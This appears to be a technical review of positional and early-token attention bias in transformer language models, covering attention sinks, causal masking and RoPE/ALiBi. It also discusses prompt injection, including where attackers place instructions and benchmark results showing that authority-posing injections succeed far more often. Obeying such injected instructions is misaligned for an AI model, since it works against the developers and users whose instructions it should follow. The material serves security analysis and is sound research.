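# Attention bias toward earlier text in long-context language models and its security implications

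## How attention works, and four meanings of "favouring earlier text"

A language model has positional bias if its behaviour changes when the same text is moved to a different place in its input. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two familiar forms: a preference for certain answer labels in multiple-choice tests, regardless of what the answers say, and difficulty using a document in the middle of a long input. An advantage for text near the start is called primacy, and an advantage for text near the end is called recency. Primacy matters for security because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model should only read. If models reliably favoured early text, the attacker would know to put the instruction near the start. Whether this follows depends on what "favour" and "early" mean, and both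 words have more than one sense.

### Tokens, queries, keys and values

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context is all the tokens it can read when it produces the next one. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. Nearly all current models are based on the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

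Attention is the step at which information moves from one token to another. From each token's vector the model computes three more, using matrices it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind a token has to offer, and the value carries the information itself. To update token $i$, the model multiplies its query with the key of each token $j$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides the sum by the square root of the key's length, so that long vectors do not produce huge numbers, and the result is a score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

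$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}}$$

The weights that token $i$ assigns lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Token $i$ then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

The condition $\ell \le i$ under the sum is the causal mask: a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A model that writes from left to right needs this rule, because at the moment of writing the later tokens do not exist. Vaswani and colleagues enforce it by setting every forbidden score to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. With invented scores, the weights for a four-token sentence might look like this (each row shows how one token divides its attention):

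| | The | cat | sat | down | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **cat** | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **sat** | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |
| **down** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 1 |

The last row comes from scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83. The weight on "sat" is 7.39 divided by 13.83, or 0.53.

A real layer runs several such computations side by side, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used eight heads per layer and reported that they learned visibly different jobs. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds the attention output to the token's existing vector, so the token keeps what it already had. A small network then processes each token separately before the next layer. From the second layer on, the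 vectors that a token attends to already mix information from several tokens. "Down" can pick up something about "cat" directly or through "sat", and in a model with dozens of layers the number of such routes is enormous. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector.

### How a model keeps track of order

The score formula does not include position. Without the mask, shuffling the tokens would not change the result for each token. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) points out that attention loses the order of a sentence, apart from what the mask implies, so designers have to supply it through a positional encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector before the first layer. Two later methods act on the attention scores instead.

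Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, is the more common of them. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *RoFormer*. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between their rotations affects the score, so positions 110 and 107 have the same effect as positions 10 and 7. Different pairs turn at very different speeds. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, calculate that in a typical set-up with a context of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair turns more than 5,215 times while the slowest covers about a hundredth of one turn. The fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the slow ones barely change with distance. Su and colleagues presented RoPE as weakening the link between tokens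 as distance grows, which would build in a preference for recent text. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, dispute that this happens in general. The link weakens with distance when queries and keys are constant vectors, which is rare in practice. With random vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance, and for any query and distance, one can construct a key that scores highest at that distance. In Google's Gemma 7B, they found heads that use the fast pairs to attend almost only to the previous token. RoPE therefore allows a model to prefer near or far text, depending on its training.

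ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, is blunter. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty from each score before softmax, equal to the distance between the two tokens times a slope $m$:

$$s_{ij} - m\,(i-j)$$

Each head has its own slope, which stays fixed throughout training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. For a key 100 tokens back, the head with the gentlest slope subtracts about 0.4 from the attention score, which cuts the token's share of attention to roughly two thirds of what an equally well-matched token at distance zero would get. The head with the steepest slope subtracts 50, which leaves the token with almost no attention. Press and colleagues say that this biases the model towards recent text.

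### Four claims about early text

Someone who writes that a model "favours earlier text" may have any of these in mind:

1. Early tokens receive more attention weight.
2. Early tokens have more influence on the output.
3. The model finds facts more often when they stand early.
4. The model obeys instructions more often when they stand early.

They sound like one claim in increasing order of practical importance. Each needs its own evidence, though.

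Attention weight is the easiest to observe, since anyone with access to the model's internals can read it directly, but it needs a baseline. If all the scores in the four-token table were equal, "The" would receive 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 from the four rows, about 2.08 of the total of 4, and "down" would receive 0.25. The first token would receive more than half of all attention in the table merely because every token can attend to it. In trained models, the first token also tends to act as an attention sink, receiving heavy attention regardless of its content.

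A token can receive a large attention weight and still have little influence on the output. The weight multiplies the token's value vector, so if that vector is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing. Other heads may also counteract its contribution, the residual connection carries the old representation forward unchanged, and later layers may not use what an earlier layer gathered. The same caution applies to attention weights multiplied through many layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights to prove that the causal mask shifts accumulated attention towards the first token as depth grows.

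Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured contribution to the prediction instead. They slid a ten-word window along a text, so that the same words passed through every position, and used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each position contributed at each layer of four models. If position made no difference, the first two positions and the last two would each contribute 20%. In the early layers, the last two contributed about 30 to 40%, and the first two contributed more than 25% in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo. Deeper in the network, the share of the first two was lower, while the share of the last two kept growing. Scrambling the words left these profiles almost unchanged. The results show recency bias with faint primacy, which is very different from the pattern that attention sinks suggest. However, ten words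 is a very short context, though they also tried fifty. The figures for deep layers also need care, because by then the vector of the last word has absorbed information from the earlier words, so its large share does not show that the early words stopped mattering.

Influence, in turn, is different from finding facts. An early passage that misleads the model has a lot of influence but lowers accuracy. Conversely, a model's poor use of a passage doesn't show that the passage has no influence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) argues against cutting the middle out of long inputs because models use it poorly, since they may still be using that text, and cutting it removes the answer if the answer is there.

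To test retrieval, experimenters keep the question and the documents fixed, move the one document that contains the answer, and count correct replies at each position. Li and colleagues did this with twenty documents, five positions and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Chance may explain a good part of a two-point gap on 500 questions. A model that did best with the answer document first could also have the same gap as one that did best with it last, so positional bias in this sense may have nothing to do with primacy.

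Answering a question requires reasoning about a fact as well as finding it. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) scored retrieval and reasoning separately and found that reasoning accuracy varied much less with position when the model had retrieved the right passage. For Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, it was nearly the same at every position. Much of the apparent effect of position on reasoning is therefore probably an effect on retrieval.

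Obeying an instruction differs from retrieving a fact because an instruction inside a document competes with what the developer and the user asked for. A well-trained model should read and understand such an instruction without following it. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of injected instructions in long documents, suggests how much retrieval and obedience can differ. When GPT-4.1 screened résumés, the attacker's result occurred in 5% of cases with no attack, 18% with a plainly worded injection, and 98% with an injection that posed as a message from someone in authority. The model probably read both injections but usually followed only the second, since it is hard to believe that it overlooked the plain one four times out of five and almost never missed the other. If wording can change obedience that much, a curve of retrieval accuracy by position is weak evidence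 about where an instruction will succeed.

### Prompt injection, and two senses of "early"

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, divides the model's input into three parts: a system message from the developer, a message from the user, and data such as retrieved documents, web pages, emails or tool outputs. The model should follow the first two and treat the data only as content. Prompt injection is attacker-written text that gets the model to act against those trusted instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the user message. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who plants the text in the data, and the user may never see it. The survey cites confirmed cases, including a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the victim clicking anything. A jailbreak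 instead targets the model's own safety training, and it can work where there is no trusted instruction to override.

A typical prompt for an assistant that answers questions from documents might look like this. The lengths are invented, but the levels of authority follow the survey's summary of what several vendors publish.

| Tokens | Part | Who writes it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | System message | Developer | High |
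| 501–550 | User's request | User | Medium |
| 551–3,550 | Document A | Outsider | None |
| 3,551–6,550 | Document B | Outsider | None |
| 6,551–9,550 | Document C | Attacker | None |

Suppose the attacker puts an instruction in the first line of document C. The instruction is at the very start of the untrusted document, but it is at token 6,551 of the whole prompt, more than two thirds of the way through. If the search software had returned document C first, the same line would be at token 551. The attacker controls where the instruction appears within the document, the software usually determines where the document appears in the prompt, and the developer controls the opening of the prompt. A direct attacker, who writes the user message, has little advantage because that message also comes after the system message.

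If models do obey the earliest instructions in the whole prompt most readily, this bias favours the developer in a layout like this one, and an attacker who controls the last document would benefit from recency instead. However, some applications put the documents before the question, as Li and colleagues did in their retrieval test. If such an application has no system message, an outsider's text could open the prompt. The developer can avoid this by changing the layout.

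Researchers do not always specify whether "the start" means the start of the prompt or the start of a document within it. Liu and colleagues found that injections in the middle or at the end of an untrusted document succeeded more often than injections at the front, especially in email summaries and code review. Because they measured position within the document, the result bears on where an attacker should write within a file, and only indirectly on whether models favour the first tokens of a prompt.

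## Why causal masking gives early tokens more influence

Even when every token spreads its attention evenly, the first token has more influence than the others after one layer, and a second layer widens the gap. By then, the later tokens carry some information from the first, so attending to any of them also brings in some of that information. Wu and colleagues analyzed how this effect develops as the number of layers grows.

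### The mask as a graph

In a graph of causal attention, each token is a point, and an arrow runs from token $j$ to token $i$ wherever $i$ may attend to $j$. The causal mask makes every arrow run from an earlier token to a later one, except for a loop from each token to itself. Information passing through several layers follows a route with one arrow per layer. The first token has one route to the fourth in one layer, four in two layers (the intermediate stop can be any of the four tokens) and ten in three. The third token also has one route to the fourth in one layer, but only two in two layers and three in three.

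Some routes carry more than others. Let $A^{(t)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $t$, so that entry $ij$ is the weight token $i$ gives to token $j$. To get the total for all routes from $j$ to $i$, multiply the weights along each route and add up the results. Matrix multiplication does exactly this:

$$P^{(t)} = A^{(t)}A^{(t-1)}\cdots A^{(0)}$$

The numbering starts at zero, so $P^{(0)}$ covers one layer and $P^{(2)}$ covers three. Each row sums to 1, and Wu and colleagues interpret $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ as the probability that token $j$ supplies the context of token $i$. It is also the probability that a random walk starting at token $i$ in the top layer ends at token $j$ of the input. In each layer, the walk jumps to one of the tokens that its current token attends to, with a probability equal to the attention weight, and then moves down a layer.

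This walk can stay where it is or jump towards the start, but it can never move forward. Once it reaches the first token it stays there, since the first token can attend only to itself. Theorem 4.1 is the formal version. For every token $i$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1$$

and for every token $j$ after the first,

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$$

Here $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1, and every permitted token receives an attention weight of at least $\varepsilon$. This floor exists because softmax never produces an exact zero and the theorem assumes that the query, key and value matrices are bounded. The bound follows from the floor and the causal mask, regardless of what the text means. A walk that ends at token $j$ must have stayed at $j$ or later in every layer. In each layer, at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of the weight goes to the $j-1$ tokens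 before $j$, and a walk that lands on one of those cannot come back.

Uniform attention makes the numbers easy to follow. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and everything before it. The fourth token of a four-token text then draws on the input as follows:

| Layers | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
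| 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

If four tokens each attend equally to themselves and all earlier tokens, the last token has no positional bias after one layer, because it takes a quarter of its content from each token. In the second layer, it again takes a quarter from each, but those tokens already got 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of their content from the first token. The first token's share of the last token's content is now the average of those fractions, or 0.52.

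At realistic depths, the theorem gives no practical guarantee that the first token will have more influence than the second. The floor $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller than one divided by the number of tokens, so in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the bound for the second token shrinks by less than 0.01% per layer. The bound can be much tighter for tokens far from the start. Uniform attention collapses onto the first token far faster than the bound requires. From token 10,000, the walk takes about 11 layers on average to reach the first token. Large models have dozens of layers, so if their attention were uniform, the first token would have nearly all the influence.

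### Windows, prefixes and distance penalties

Some models use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to the most recent $w$ tokens, itself included. Most tokens can then no longer attend directly to the first token, but Wu and colleagues prove that this only delays the collapse. With 10,001 tokens and a window of 1,001, the last token can reach the first through ten layers, and from there the same trap operates. The weight still ends up on the first token of the whole text, not on the first token of each window.

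Wu and colleagues explain this with centre nodes, which are tokens from which arrows lead, directly or through other tokens, to every other token. Under a causal mask or a sliding window, the only centre node is the first token. A prefix mask, which lets the first $K$ tokens attend to one another and all later tokens attend to them, has $K$ centre nodes. The weight then collapses onto the whole prefix, and each prefix token keeps a share that does not vanish. Attention sinks also appear on the centre nodes in each case, which they take as support for the theory.

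A penalty on distance works against the drift. With ALiBi, each layer reduces the weight on a token $x$ positions back by a factor of about $e^{-xm}$, where $m$ is the slope. But the number of routes to that token grows with both distance and depth. Up to a constant factor, the accumulated weight is the product of the two:

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-xm}$$

This expression peaks at a distance of roughly $t/(e^m-1)$. For a 32-layer model ($t=31$) whose heads all had a slope of 1/2, the peak would be about 48 tokens back. With a slope of 1/256, it would be about 7,900 tokens back, and in any shorter prompt the expression would be largest at the earliest token. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the prompt, while a steeper slope moves it towards the end.

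Wu and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for RoPE, with a much weaker penalty because the slowest dimension pairs rotate by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Their result assumes that queries and keys point in nearly the same direction before rotation. Barbero and colleagues showed that attention under RoPE need not weaken with distance when queries and keys can vary freely, so the RoPE theorem covers a special case.

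### Tests on small networks

Wu and colleagues trained small networks on a matching task to see whether the drift affects what a network can do. Each input contained eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query from the same class as at least one of the items. The network had to give the matching label. In the first experiment, the position of the matching item was random, so the training data favoured no position. The test used classes the network had never seen. Wu and colleagues put the same vector at two positions with different labels, then compared accuracy when the correct label was at the earlier position with accuracy when it was at the later one.

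Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly, whichever positional encoding they used. The ALiBi-style penalty reduced this bias considerably and RoPE reduced it less, as the theory predicts. Since nothing in the data rewarded early positions, the bias must come from the network's design or from how training acts on it. The networks read only eight items each, using single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier. The results confirm that the mechanism can affect accuracy, but they don't show how large the effect is in a language model.

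In a second experiment, the answer always matched the first or the last item in the data. A two-layer network with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour the first position and failed to learn the last. With a positional encoding, networks learned both, and accuracy was high at the ends and low between them, a U shape that researchers call "lost in the middle". The U shape did not appear when the training data favoured only the first, middle or last position, or no position. In these networks, the mask produced a bias toward the first position by itself, but the U shape also needed training data with answers at both ends.

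### What residual connections change

Theorem 4.1 applies to a network with one attention head per layer, no residual connections, no feed-forward layers (the small networks that process each token separately) and an unlimited number of layers. It also covers only the information that values carry. In a real model, changing an early token can alter the attention weights, and the product of matrices does not account for that effect.

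The residual connection is the omission that matters most for the prediction. In the limit of many rounds of mixing, every token would contain information from the first token alone, and the model could not predict text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares this over-mixing to stirring many colours of paint until only one is left. The residual connection slows it by adding each token's previous content back after every round.

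The four-token example shows the effect. Let each layer be an equal average of uniform attention and the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was. The last token's weights become:

| Layers | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

After two layers, the influence profile is U-shaped, and the last token has more influence than the first. By the fifth layer, the peak at the end of the sequence has disappeared, and after ten layers the first token dominates again. A residual connection with a fixed share therefore delays the collapse toward the first token but does not prevent it.

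Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Let $\lambda_t$ be the share of layer $t$ that comes from attention, with the remaining $1-\lambda_t$ coming from the residual path. With infinitely many layers, all the weight still moves to the first token if the attention shares add up to infinity, but not if their sum is finite. For example, if the shares were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the last token in the four-token example would keep about 0.42 of the weight on itself however many layers followed. Real models have a finite number of layers, so the theorem cannot sort them into those that collapse and those that don't, but it suggests measuring attention's total contribution across layers.

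In ten pretrained models with 28 to 80 layers, they estimated $\lambda_t$ at each layer by comparing the size of the attention output with that of the vector it is added to, allowing for partial cancellation between the two. They used these shares to predict how much each position influences the next-token prediction. They then compared the predicted influence with gradients, which measure how strongly the predicted word's probability responds to a small change in each input token. The main tests used 1,000 passages of 256 tokens. They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the passage length.

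Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the attention-only calculation had an average error of 0.62. Giving attention a fixed share of one half reduced the error only to 0.60, while using the measured shares reduced it to 0.09. The uniform example suggests why one half is far too large a share, although real attention is not uniform. Over 256 tokens, the random walk takes about 7 layers on average to reach the first token, or about 14 if it stays put half the time, and all these models are at least twice as deep as that.

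Herasimchyk and colleagues also scaled the attention output up or down in six models, and primacy and recency shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. This is better evidence than a close fit, because they changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. However, they predict only influence, and leave the link between a U-shaped influence profile and actual failures to find information to future work.

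### Where recency comes from

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objects that a theory which takes its mixing shares from trained models cannot fully separate architecture from training. His alternative is to study models before training. Random queries and keys have an expected score of zero, so each token attends almost uniformly to everything before it, and the four-token example becomes a fair description of a real network. For a long text, let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the length. Without residual connections, its influence on the last token after $H$ layers is

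$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, this influence is 1 at every position. With two or more, it rises without limit towards the start of the text. Across $H$ layers, residual connections with a constant attention share $\alpha$ add a spike of height $(1-\alpha)^H$ at the last token.

Chowdhury measured the influence of each position in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens and found the predicted U-shaped pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between theory and measurement. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use a different positional encoding, also produced a U. These results are good evidence that the shape does not require training.

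His description of the middle as a "dead zone" is less convincing. The factorial in the formula makes the influence of middle tokens tiny in a network without residual connections, but his formula for networks with residual connections adds terms that increase it. With 24 layers and an attention share of 5% (an invented figure), a token halfway through the text has about 55% of the influence it would have if all tokens had equal influence, while the last token has about 29% of the total. The ratio between the ends and the middle is enormous mainly because the peaks at the ends are so high and narrow.

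In Chowdhury's formula, as in the two-layer example with weights of 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, only the last token benefits from the residual connection. Influence otherwise declines steadily from the start of the text to the end. A sentence placed fifty tokens before the end of a prompt would therefore gain nothing from the residual connection.

Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon*, propose a different source of recency that would affect such a sentence. In their model, tokens are points on a circle that are gradually pulled by earlier tokens, with an ALiBi-like penalty on distance. The output is the vocabulary item closest to the last token's final position. They prove that, for random tokens and a sufficiently shallow network, the probability that this output matches the token at a given earlier position is U-shaped,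 with a single minimum. Primacy comes from the causal mask, as in the other theories, and the rise towards the end comes from the distance penalty. Both effects are small, because the part of the accuracy that depends on position is inversely proportional to prompt length. The theorem therefore explains the curve's shape but not large drops in accuracy in long prompts.

The theories are compatible if the residual connection protects the final token and a preference for nearby tokens spreads the advantage to the text before it. Training can also create that preference. Chowdhury found that in pretrained Qwen2, the peak at the end had widened to cover the last 10 to 15% of the tokens. Normalisation, a rescaling step in each layer, may contribute too. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite a proof by Kim and colleagues (2026) that it favours recent tokens in a simplified model.

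### Architecture or training data

Training could remove or reverse a bias that exists beforehand. Chowdhury compared the same Qwen2 architecture before and after pretraining and found that the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000, so ordinary training deepened the valley. He takes this to mean that the architecture constrains what the model learns. But the valley might also deepen because attending to the beginning and end helps the model predict its training text, and comparing one model before and after training can't distinguish the two explanations.

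Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue for the second reading. They trained two GPT-2 models and a Llama model from scratch on memory tests borrowed from psychology, using lists of 64 items. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the second task favoured recent items, as expected. When trained on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled almost everything but tended to begin its answers with items from either end of the list.

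Primacy is harder to attribute to the task, since repeating a whole list rewards every position equally. Models trained only on that task had near-perfect recall, and their primacy was mostly a tendency to start their answers at the top of the list. To test whether the architecture was responsible, Salvatore and colleagues gave the same task to two other kinds of network. T5, whose encoder reads the list without a causal mask, showed no primacy. A recurrent network, which reads tokens in order but has no masked attention layers, showed strong primacy. Reading from left to right therefore seems to contribute to primacy, but it cannot do so only through the attention-layer routes in Theorem 4.1. This evidence is only suggestive because the networks also differ in other ways.

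The most direct test of training data concerns dense retrievers, search models that turn a query and each document into vectors and return the documents with the closest match. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) divided Wikipedia articles into three parts and had a language model write questions that only one part could answer. They kept a question only if three other models agreed on which part answered it. About 70% of the remaining questions concerned the opening third. This may be because encyclopedia articles put their main facts first, although the checking may also have favoured questions about openings.

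Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned eight pretrained models as retrievers, four with a causal mask and four without. Each training run used about 41,000 examples, with questions about the beginning, the middle or the end of a text, or an even mixture of the three. After training on one part, all eight models were best at finding information in that part. Training on the mixture reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%. For GPT-2-medium, the worst position scored 59% below the best after training on beginnings, and 8% below after training on the mixture.

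One of the eight was a TinyLlama model with a causal mask and no positional encoding. It also learned to favour the end of a document, which Wu and colleagues' small two-layer, attention-only network with the same mask and no positional encoding had failed to do. That limit evidently does not apply to a full pretrained transformer. Yu and colleagues also point out that retrievers without a causal mask commonly favour early text, so the mask isn't necessary for primacy either.

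Unlike a chatbot, a retriever compresses a document into a single vector, so the percentages do not apply to language models that write text. Still, these experiments make it hard to argue that the mask determines the direction of the bias. More plausibly, the architecture biases an untrained model towards the first and last tokens, and training strengthens, weakens or reverses this bias depending on where useful information appeared in the data. If so, models with the same mask can favour different positions, and an attacker could not work out the best position for an instruction from the architecture.

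The theorems concern the start of the whole prompt, which the developer usually controls. In one experiment relevant to the start of a document inside the prompt, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators and measured the influence of each position. Influence peaked sharply where a new document began in the pretrained Qwen2 model but not in the untrained one, so this extra influence came from training rather than the mask.

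## Why models attend so heavily to the first token

Attention in trained models is far from even, although the simplest calculations about the causal mask assume it is even. If the last token of a 4,096-token text spread its attention equally, the first token would receive about 0.02% of it. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured the first token's actual share in Meta's Llama-2-7B, averaging over 256 sequences of that length. The share was high in every layer except the lowest two, and often more than half. They called this pattern an "attention sink".

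### What breaks without the first tokens

Xiao and colleagues were trying to keep a chatbot running through very long conversations. A language model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has read, so its memory use grows with the conversation. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the next token well. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens of the book and the last 1,020.

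The first four tokens of a book hardly help predict a sentence a hundred pages later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. The model therefore depended on having tokens in those positions, but their meaning made little difference.

Removing the first token does damage because softmax redistributes its attention weight among the remaining tokens. If the first token had a weight of 0.6, the other weights used to add up to 0.4 and now add up to 1, so each becomes 2.5 times as large. If it had a weight of 0.95, each becomes 20 times as large. Heads that used to add very little to a token's vector now add a great deal, in layer after layer, and the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

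The effect on answers was just as drastic. Xiao and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B-Chat a long stream of school science questions. It answered 0.12% of the easier set correctly when it kept only recent tokens, and 91.37% when it also kept the first four. It scored 91.29% when given each question separately. Dropping the first tokens hurt some models less. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90.

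Keeping the sink did not make up for losing the rest of the early text. In one test, a version of Llama-2-7B kept the first four tokens and the last 2,044. It answered about 75% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 tokens back. On questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 11.6 with the first four tokens and the last 3,496, but 18.2 with the first and last 1,750. Xiao and colleagues attributed the difference to lost information at the start of the prompt. Early text can thus be useful for what it contains, but the sink does not explain this, because replacing the first four tokens with four line breaks works almost as well.

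### A large weight with little behind it

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) propose a metric for attention sinks in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each attention head, they average the weight that the first token receives from all the tokens in a text, including itself. A head counts as having a sink if this average exceeds 0.3, and the metric is the percentage of such heads in the model. They used texts of 64 tokens, for which the causal mask alone would give the first token an average of about 0.07 if attention were perfectly even, so the threshold is roughly four times that baseline. The threshold is still a choice, as they acknowledge, and the metric tends to fall as texts get longer.

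By this measure, 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink on the first token, as did 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Feeding the models random tokens lowered the figures only to 91%, 75% and 70%. Feeding them one token repeated 64 times removed the sink completely from the Llama and Mistral models. With RoPE, identical tokens end up with identical vectors, so nothing distinguishes the first one and the attention disperses. GPT2-XL adds a different position vector to each token, and 62% of its heads still had a sink.

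Gu and colleagues then examined the first token's key and value in Llama-3-8B. Both had a much smaller norm, or length, than those of other tokens. A short key ought to produce low scores, because the score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. But the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, and the small angle more than makes up for the short key. The short value has no such compensation. A token contributes its weight times its value, so with invented figures the contributions might be:

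| | Attention weight | Norm of value | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| A later token | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The first token receives six times as much attention and contributes less than a third as much.

To test whether a sink needs any content, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters. In one version, they gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token and fixed its value at zero, so attention paid to it added nothing to the head's output. After training, 73% of heads had their sink on the extra key and none had it on the first token, and the model predicted text as well as the ordinary version. When they instead gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value and progressively increased it, the sink moved back to the first token. This is strong evidence that sinks form where attention can contribute little,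 because the researchers changed the contribution directly and the sink moved in response.

A sink still affects the model's output in one way, by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to other tokens, which is why deleting it does so much harm. But it affects the strength of a head's output and hardly changes the content, so placing an instruction there would not give it more influence. In many models, outsiders cannot write to the first position anyway, because the software inserts a start marker there. The effect also does not extend to the start of a document later in the prompt. Even in models that Gu and colleagues trained with a sliding window, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text.

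### Explanations of the sink

Sinks form during training. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, they appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and then grew, although the training objective has no term for them. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks emerge because they prevent over-mixing, the excessive blending of tokens, which residual connections also slow. A head that puts most of its attention on a first token with a near-zero value vector barely changes the token it is updating, which on this account is how the sink limits mixing. Raw attention weights, which the theorem about the causal mask multiplies through the layers, therefore overstate how much of the first token's content such a head passes on.

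Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can alter another token's final vector. Like the theorem, the bound adds up the weighted routes between the two tokens. More layers, longer texts and more heads all increase the total, so Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in large models and in models trained on long contexts.

They checked the first prediction on Meta's Llama 3.1 family, using the same metric with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The share of heads with a sink was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. They tested the second prediction by training models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Models trained on 128-token contexts had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer contexts had many. This comparison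 is more convincing, since the three Llama models may differ in more than size. But it doesn't show that over-mixing is the reason, because a head in a longer context also has more irrelevant tokens to avoid, and a sink would help with that too.

They also tested whether the sink limits how far information spreads between tokens in Google's Gemma 7B. They changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much more when they removed the start marker, which also removed the sink. But removing the marker can break a model. In their own training runs, a model trained with a marker always in first position lost its sink without it, and its prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, the wider spread may partly reflect a general malfunction.

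One head in Gemma's first layer shows more clearly how a sink can be useful. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In the example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start marker the smallest, so the head has a strong effect after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

Xiao and colleagues had already proposed that softmax causes sinks because it makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. They suggested that the excess attention goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, and not requiring the results to sum to 1. A head can then give every token a weight near zero. In models with a billion parameters, the share of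 heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2.5%, while the prediction loss rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. When they made the weights sum to 1 again in a smaller sigmoid model, the sink returned.

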